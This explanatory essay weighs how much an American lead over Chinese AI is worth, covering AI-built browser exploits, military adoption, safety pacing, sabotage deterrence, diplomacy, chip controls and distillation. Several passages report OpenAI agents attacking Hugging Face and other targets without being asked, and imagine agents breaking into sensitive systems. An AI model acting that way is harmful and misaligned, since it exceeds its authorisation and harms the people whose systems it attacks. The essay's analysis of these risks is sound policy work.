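Finding a flaw early helps only if the fix reaches users before attackers do. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how dangerous this has become in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Firefox's developers publish their code, including security fixes, some time before the update reaches users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 what was public on the day of each release and asked it to attack the version people were then using.

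It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacker could read files from a user's computer if the user just visited a web page.

This result has limits. The researchers spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, so a beginner could not have repeated it from scratch for $1,000. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed another flaw that nobody had published, which Mozilla has since fixed. A similar effort against Chrome, at about the same cost, failed. Still, Ament and colleagues needed less than two days, while Firefox and Chrome, which now update faster than most software, do so weekly. A hospital or power company that takes months to install updates could gain very little from a four-month lead, even if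 an American model found every flaw on the first day.

A lead in hacking of the size measured so far looks more like a recurring head start than an advantage that would decide a conflict, though a long lead could still be harmful. Noahpinion imagines a China far enough ahead to break into American banks and erase people's savings, while its better model stops the United States from hitting back. This assumes that an attacker with the best model beats anyone defending with a weaker one. The public tests can't establish that, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. One real incident counts against it. In July, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort and some help from open-weight models. The scenario also leaves out sanctions and conventional force,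 which a country could use to answer an attack on its banks.

### Why armed forces may be slower

Hackers can start using a new model the day they get it, but soldiers usually need longer, and how much longer is one of the main disagreements about what a lead is worth. Anthropic claims that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can field that ability in "weeks, not years". The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, and calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" militarily.

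How easily the military can use a better model depends partly on the job. An intelligence analyst who already has a chatbot on a classified network can get a better one through a software update. Using a better model in a drone is harder, because most military AI needs a connection to distant computers, and an enemy will try to cut that connection early in a war. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI gives access only through the cloud, so the models can't be built into weapons or field equipment. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that the main obstacle is turning a prototype into a system people trust in operations. The military needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may authorise what, and connections to equipment that wasn't designed for AI. A better model provides none of these by itself. Estes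 now works for a security company, but his list is convincing.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served in Biden's Pentagon, proposed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. If the main obstacle is money, rich countries can copy the innovation fairly quickly. If it requires new careers, training and ideas about what the force is for, some forces will adopt it late or never, and those that manage it early can gain a lasting advantage. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies went further in building their way of fighting around it.

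On this theory, AI models should be easy to buy but hard to use well. Access costs far less than a warship, so price will keep few countries out. The advantage should go to the force most ready to reorganise, which may not belong to the country that trained the best model. The theory would fit AI less well if models could do much of the reorganising, for instance by cleaning up data and rewriting old software. They already program well enough to make this a serious possibility, although they can't change who has the authority to order a strike.

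Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology such as electricity is the one that spreads it furthest, which takes a broad supply of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. Such technologies bring gains only after many sectors have changed how they work, often over decades. Many other accounts of national power give most of the credit to dominance of the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised manufacturing across American industries.

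If AI resembles electricity, a seven-month lead would matter very little, and American adoption figures would be more worrying than any benchmark result. The Cipher Brief reports that Stanford's AI Index ranks the United States 24th in the world for adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% in Singapore. But high adoption is not enough to make a country a superpower without a large economy, which Singapore lacks. Ding's theory also concerns long-run economic power, so it doesn't rule out a short period in which one country can break into another's computers.

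Anthropic concedes much of Ding's point. It ranks model intelligence as the most important part of the contest but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

It is hard to establish whether the Chinese military is in fact faster. Anthropic says that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is already buying commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating groups of unmanned vehicles and for hacking. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, found that DeepSeek was part of the modernisation of military health care. Purchases show that the PLA is interested, but not that a system works or that any unit has changed how it fights.

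The Cipher Brief also claims that China can put its technology companies to work for the military immediately, while the United States has to pass a bill first. This exaggerates the American delay. Anthropic's models were on classified American networks by July 2025, and in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly, although no new money followed. The claim may also overstate how quickly the PLA can use what the companies provide, since it has old equipment and cautious commanders like any other large force.

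### Working out the usable window

A simple sum shows how a model lead and a military's speed combine. Call the time a military needs to put a new ability into regular use its fielding time. Then

usable window = capability lag + rival's fielding time − own fielding time.

Suppose the rival's labs are seven months behind the leader's, and the rival's military needs 12 months to field a new ability while the leader's military needs 24. The rival's forces would have the ability in month 19 and the leader's in month 24. The leader's window is 7 + 12 − 24 = −5 months, so its forces get the ability five months after the rival's, even though its labs had it first.

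| Capability lag | Rival's fielding time | Own fielding time | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12 months | 24 months | −5 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 0 |
| 24 months | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 12 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 12 months | 1 month | 18 months |

These numbers are illustrative, since neither government publishes its fielding times. The second and third rows use the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes the United States can secure with tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models. With a 12-month lead, the two forces would field the ability on the same day. Cutting the American fielding time to a year would achieve more than a 12-month lead, without any change in what China's labs can do. Anthropic and other labs would still benefit from a longer lead, because they sell to customers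 who adopt AI much faster than armies do.

The calculation leaves out an advantage for the leader. A military that takes 24 months to prepare can still install the newest model at the end, if it has built its systems so that models are easy to swap. Its forces may then be equipped later than a rival's, but with a better model. After that, each new model might take only weeks to field. Anthropic's claim is therefore more plausible for a military that has already done this preparation than for one that is just starting.

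The same arithmetic applies to defending against hackers, with the time needed to patch replacing the time needed to field. Attackers may need only a day or two to prepare, so defenders have little more than the capability lag to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed. A four-month lag is enough for an organisation that needs one month to do this, but it leaves one that needs six months exposed for two.

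### Whose lead it is

All of this depends on the American government sharing in any lead that an American company holds, and a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 showed that it may not. Anthropic had been the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Talks later broke down because Anthropic would not waive its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American firm, and Anthropic sued.

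In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reads the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran at the time, so it is hard to see how the product could have been too risky to buy.

The Pentagon could make a serious argument. Elected governments answer for how a country fights, and a commander can't plan a lawful mission around a system whose supplier might object to it. Trump's June memorandum addresses much the same worry by demanding that no company be able to switch off a system that American personnel rely on. But a company that knows how often its model makes mistakes has good reason to refuse to let it choose targets, and a customer that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Anthropic also had an image as the cautious lab to protect,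 and the Pentagon was setting a precedent for its dealings with every other supplier.

The damage to the country's position depends on how easily the Pentagon can replace one lab with another. OpenAI and Google have models close to Anthropic's, so the loss in capability might amount to weeks. Moving to a new supplier on classified networks probably takes longer, and that delay adds to America's fielding time in the sum above. The June memorandum requires buying from several labs, which makes a state less dependent on any one of them.

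Washington has more power to stop a company than to direct it. It can block sales abroad, as it did with Anthropic's newest models in June, but doing so doesn't give American soldiers a working system. The government also has little AI capacity of its own. Segal contrasts about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The labs also understand their models better than the officials who are supposed to oversee them do.

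Segal argues that Chinese companies and the state don't always want the same things, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command, and that this stability is one of China's advantages. That may well be true of military contracts, but Chinese labs still give much of their work away. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, and any American agency could study GLM-5.3 the same way. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves. If they do, American testers will find it harder to tell how far ahead the United States is, and defenders will get less warning of what the next Chinese model can do.

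## Whether a lead buys time for safety or feeds a race

Some of the people most worried about AI's dangers want the United States well ahead for reasons that have little to do with hacking or weapons. They think a country can be careful only if no rival is close behind. Their critics answer that the effort to get that far ahead makes everyone careless.

### The breathing-room argument

Anthropic makes the case at length in *2028*, its policy paper of May 2026. It wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, so that after an American lab makes a leap like Mythos Preview, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies would use this "breathing room" to set rules for the technology, and Washington would have more to bargain with in Beijing. For this to work, four things have to be true:

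1. A country with a long lead can spend months testing a model, or stop work on it, and still be first.
2. Its companies and government will use the time that way.
3. Beijing will concede more when it is far behind than when it is nearly level.
4. China won't respond to a growing American lead by taking more risks or striking back.

Anthropic defends these mostly by describing what would happen if Chinese labs were level with American ones. Companies in both countries, it says, would rush out models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety results as of 2025. Those are decent reasons to dislike a close race, but they don't show that American companies would slow down if they had a longer lead.

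There is good reason to doubt that they would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the top American labs usually trail one another by a few months at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's closest competitors are therefore American, and they would be just as close if every Chinese lab fell two years behind.

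### What seven months would allow

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had proposed dealing with both races through what he calls pacing, which means slowing the growth of models' abilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He was persuaded because AI was speeding up the building of new AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Under his plan, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democracies would agree on common limits with their governments' support, and those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

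He attaches a condition, which Qian quotes. Democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects that keep going at full speed would otherwise pull ahead. If the lead is seven months and the Chinese pace never changes, the two countries draw level after

7 months ÷ (1 − American speed),

where American speed is a fraction of the normal rate. A complete stop uses up the lead in seven months, half speed in 14 and three-quarter speed in 28. In every case American labs give up seven months of progress in total, which is five months less than the one year Amodei hopes for and 17 months less than two.

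A lead of 12 to 24 months would be long enough for what he wants, but only if the United States used all of it for that purpose. Anthropic also expects the lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing, and it can't do either once the labs have used it up on safety.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because Chinese labs learn a lot from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if their developers couldn't follow American advances. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs have fewer advances to follow and should slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on compute or automated research to remove a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Delaying the release of finished models might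 not reduce the lead at all, but it doesn't slow the growth of abilities inside the labs, which is much of what Amodei fears. The estimates rest on thin evidence about how much copying helps.

The measures Amodei has proposed are much smaller than a year's delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his November essay, proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, estimated a range for how long each step would delay advanced AI in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The shorter delays are mostly for AI that fully automates AI research, and the longer ones for AI that can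 do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to dangerous or highly capable AI | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | About 1% |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues | 2 to 4 weeks | 7% to 13% |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 months | 29% to 71% |
| The extra time Amodei hopes for | 12 to 24 months | 171% to 343% |

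Lifland's figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and a lead could grow or shrink once AI does most of the research. Still, every proposed measure would delay US labs by no more than their present lead, even if Chinese labs don't slow down, so the fear that China will overtake is a weak objection to any of them. It is a much stronger objection to slowing down alone for as long as Amodei hopes, and stronger still to doing so for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary. Lifland concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming slowly if the talks fail. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the Chinese threat manageable, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further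 after catching up.

Several of these people have money at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A reputation for caution may also help it win customers and staff. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that rules written around labs with many lawyers would let those labs keep newcomers out. Argil itself would rather not have such rules. Neither interest affects the arithmetic, but Anthropic's might explain why its 14-day wait is so much shorter than the one it wants Congress to impose on everybody.

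### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". Qian thinks the flaw in this approach is that, if nobody says how large a lead would be enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason to put off regulation. She argues that the target keeps moving because people in Washington widen the comparison, pointing to Chinese engineers, electricity or data when Chinese models are behind.

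She finds most of these worries exaggerated. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

Anthropic does name a number, contrary to her claim that nobody does, but it presents 12 to 24 months as a lead that the United States might be able to secure and doesn't promise that anyone would slow down on reaching it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". This reasoning has no natural stopping point, since every month would count just as much with a lead of 18 months.

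By Epoch AI's measure, the lag reached 14 months in May 2024, which is inside the range Anthropic now wants. American labs didn't use it to slow down, and Washington tightened its chip controls again that December. This fits Qian's prediction, but it is only a rough test because the models of the time were much weaker. Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when there was less to learn from the systems that existed. The episode therefore shows that a long lead doesn't produce caution by itself, but it doesn't show what would happen now.

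Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against Qian. It delayed its next model with a lead over China of roughly half a year, without waiting for a longer lead. Her criticism fits President Trump better. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Trump replied that the country couldn't risk losing its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

Supporters of a long lead could answer her by committing in advance to a number and a way of measuring it. They would also have to say what the lead is for. Making up for slow military adoption could use up a 12-month lead and leave the labs no time for safety work, while testing a new model for three months requires a much shorter lead.

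### Whether chasing a lead creates the race

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the habit of giving up safety rules to get ahead the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that each country drops its safeguards because it fears the other will, and both end up more exposed to weapons, disinformation and AI that nobody can control. He says any gain in speed is temporary because rivals catch up within months, and cites a performance gap that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That looks like the same kind of percentage that Stanford took from Arena's user votes, so it is a poor measure of how fast China caught up. His conclusion doesn't depend on the figure, though, because even a lead of four to eight months is short compared with how long a law lasts.

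Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue more generally in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it self-defeating. In their account, a country would race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only if it expected a decisive military advantage. But that prospect would give its rival a strong reason to stop it by force. A system that powerful would also be very hard to control, and whoever did control it could threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same.

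Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputes that there was a two-sided race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that Americans have exaggerated China's pursuit of AGI and that their talk of a race could provoke one. Chan's testimony to Congress about Beijing's focus on adoption supports his view. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's stated ambitions count against it, as does the 2017 plan, which came out before most of the American rhetoric.

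Both camps think a close race is dangerous, but they disagree about whether trying to get ahead makes it less close or more desperate. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a small model that allows for both effects, in which two teams are building a powerful AI. Each team picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of capability minus *s* finishes first. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if the other team wins safely. The number *e*, for enmity, is how much a team hates to lose, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

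Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and both teams know it. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back as long as the second amount is at least as large, which means that the leader can safely choose

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

A longer lead therefore allows more safety, as Anthropic says, but frightening the rival reduces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complete safety would delay the leader by 12 months. With a seven-month lead, Δ is 7/12, or about 0.58, and if *e* is 0.7 the leader can choose a safety level of 0.83. If the leader extends its lead to nine months in a way that convinces the rival that losing would be a catastrophe, Δ rises to 0.75 but *e* rises to 1, so the safety level falls to 0.75 and a disaster becomes more likely.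 The model treats each country as one team in a race with a finish line, which Anthropic itself says the AI contest doesn't have. But it shows that the effect of a longer lead on safety can't be judged without some idea of how the rival will react.

Evidence about that reaction is limited. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal. Trump rejected it. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global governance. Amodei had asked for both a slowdown and tougher measures against Chinese labs in the same essay, so the newspaper's reaction was predictable. It may also be partly for show, because Beijing would object to chip controls whatever reason Americans gave.

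How a country extends its lead also matters. If American labs gain three months by working faster and then pause for three months, the dangerous models arrive on the same date as before. The pause still helps, because researchers can study a stronger model before moving on. If export controls slow Chinese labs by three months instead, American labs can pause for three months and the dangerous models arrive later. Amodei's argument is much stronger for a lead gained by slowing China. But Beijing is likely to see that policy as hostile, which raises *e*.

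### Deterrence by sabotage

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had already given an alarming answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, invests in AI and defence companies. Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which sold data and services to AI labs and the Pentagon.

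Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no state will make an open bid for dominance through AI, because every government can foresee that its rivals would try to stop the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If a state came close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would fear being dominated if it succeeded and being endangered by a runaway system if it lost control. Either outcome would threaten their survival, so they would have strong reasons to stop the project. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, and finally attack its power supply or bomb its data centres.

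They still want the United States to compete, make more chips at home and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. But they oppose a crash programme to reach superintelligence first and use it to control everyone else. Their theory implies that an overwhelming American advantage could invite aggression, whereas Anthropic predicts that it would deter aggression.

*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) argues that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects probably won't work as a deterrent. Progress in AI is gradual and mostly hidden inside companies, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch, and a foreign government without spies in the company might not have known it existed. A rival could therefore strike too early, against a model that posed little threat, or too late.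 Sabotage might also achieve little. Developers keep copies of their models and can restart training elsewhere, so an attack that risked a war might delay them by only a few weeks. That makes the threat of sabotage less believable.

Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty, and that a government may hold back if there is even a modest chance of losing its largest data centres. That is plausible for physical attacks on a few huge sites, but less so once the computing is spread across many. The full theory remains a conjecture about how governments would behave in a situation none has faced. It is much easier to believe a weaker version, in which China has more reason to spy on American labs and break into them the further ahead they get. Keeping a long lead would then require better security. One of the two reasons Amodei gave for delaying the next model was to secure it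 better.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

If an AI system accidentally broke into another country's computers, the break-in could look exactly like sabotage. American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss this risk, among other dangers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines an incident like OpenAI's in which the agents get into sensitive American or Chinese systems. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that it wasn't attacking.

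The two governments held their first talks on AI in 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel's usefulness will depend on details that were still unsettled in mid-November. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff the channel on each side.

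In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said he expected the next meeting to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

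Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nobody has explained what counts as major. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither the military pledge nor the incident channel. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's announcement but commit China to much less.

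Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks. If so, a lead helps bargaining at least as much by reassuring the leader as by putting pressure on the follower. The talks took place when American models were roughly four to eight months ahead, so agreements this modest can't require Anthropic's 12 to 24 months. The wish to stay ahead that let Trump talk also made him reluctant to accept limits. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

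American pressure didn't stop the talks, either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls to keep Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned chips, though analysts quoted in the article expected Beijing to answer further restrictions with its own. This is mild evidence that competing hard doesn't make cooperation impossible. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its advantage.

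Beijing can restrict the rare earths that American missile and drone makers need, and Chan said in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Washington has to be careful for that reason. The same meetings also covered tariffs, farm exports and Iran, so it is hard to say what the AI lead contributed to the result.

So far China has agreed to things that require almost no sacrifice. An incident channel protects both countries, and few generals want to hand a major operation over to a machine. A better test of bargaining from strength would be whether Beijing makes a major concession, such as allowing foreign inspectors into its data centres or accepting a limit on training its best models. Lifland's plan depends on such a deal, but Chan considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

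## Chips, distillation and how a lead is lost

In practice, slowing Chinese AI mostly means keeping advanced chips away from Chinese companies. The United States has tried to do that since 2022, yet Chinese models are still only about four to eight months behind American ones, partly because Chinese labs use a lot of American technology. They buy some American chips legally, smuggle others, rent more in third countries, and train their models on the outputs of American models.

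### The compute advantage

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that favours slowing AI down, says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Anthropic cites a study that forecasts a ratio of about 11 if America tightens its controls. Tighter controls ought to raise the ratio, so the two estimates must measure different things, and the difference between them doesn't show a change over time.

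The gap in production is wider. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, and it can't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

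China's own factories could not supply most of its compute. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of it will come from American chips. If Chinese companies had only the other third, a US lead in compute of 16 to one would become 48 to one.

An individual lab can also have little compute even when its country has a lot. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

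### Chips that China buys legally

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later extended the limits to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them. President Trump has changed course several times since. His administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's best chip.

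In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule under which it reviews certain advanced chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China can't exceed half the number that go to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and eligible chips face a 25% tariff.

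By May 11 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None of the chips had shipped by May 11, and Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers.

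It later let some through. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending October 25. Spread over all 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price, so either Nvidia must have booked most of those sales at another time or the count is too high. On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped the shipments but did not say why.

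Some purchases need no licence. Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia sells these cards mainly for gaming and design, and they fall just under the legal limits.

### Smuggling

Smugglers usually order servers for a customer in a country that can buy them freely, then send them on to China. This is already illegal, so the difficulty is enforcement. In the largest known case, prosecutors in March charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. That figure is an allegation about one scheme, and nobody outside the trade knows how much is smuggled in total.

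Enforcement can work when the transit country cooperates. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

Some technical evidence also suggests that Chinese labs use chips they aren't allowed to buy. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. But the patterns can't show where the chips were, since a lab that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would presumably leave the same traces as one that smuggled them into Shanghai.

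### Renting chips abroad

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in someone else's data centre. 80,000 Hours considers this the biggest of the three chip channels. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rents from the American company Oracle. Most of the rented capacity, though, is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives that filled their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

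Until November this appeared to be legal. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS reaffirmed in May that this requirement covers overseas subsidiaries. But BIS had advised that selling computing time wasn't an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would close this gap, but the Senate has not passed it.

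The administration then acted without Congress. Under a rule in force since November 19, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned.

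The threshold applies to each data centre, or to several that work as one, so Chinese companies could still rent smaller batches of chips at many separate sites. That would be adequate for serving customers but a poor way to train a large model.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate computing services, since BIS itself had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks.

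### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. A lab asks a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and as much of the reasoning as it can get, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor uses fake accounts to distill their models.

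In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot. Labs also buy access through a grey market of resellers that hide where the requests come from.

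In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the true cost of the data the company took from American models.

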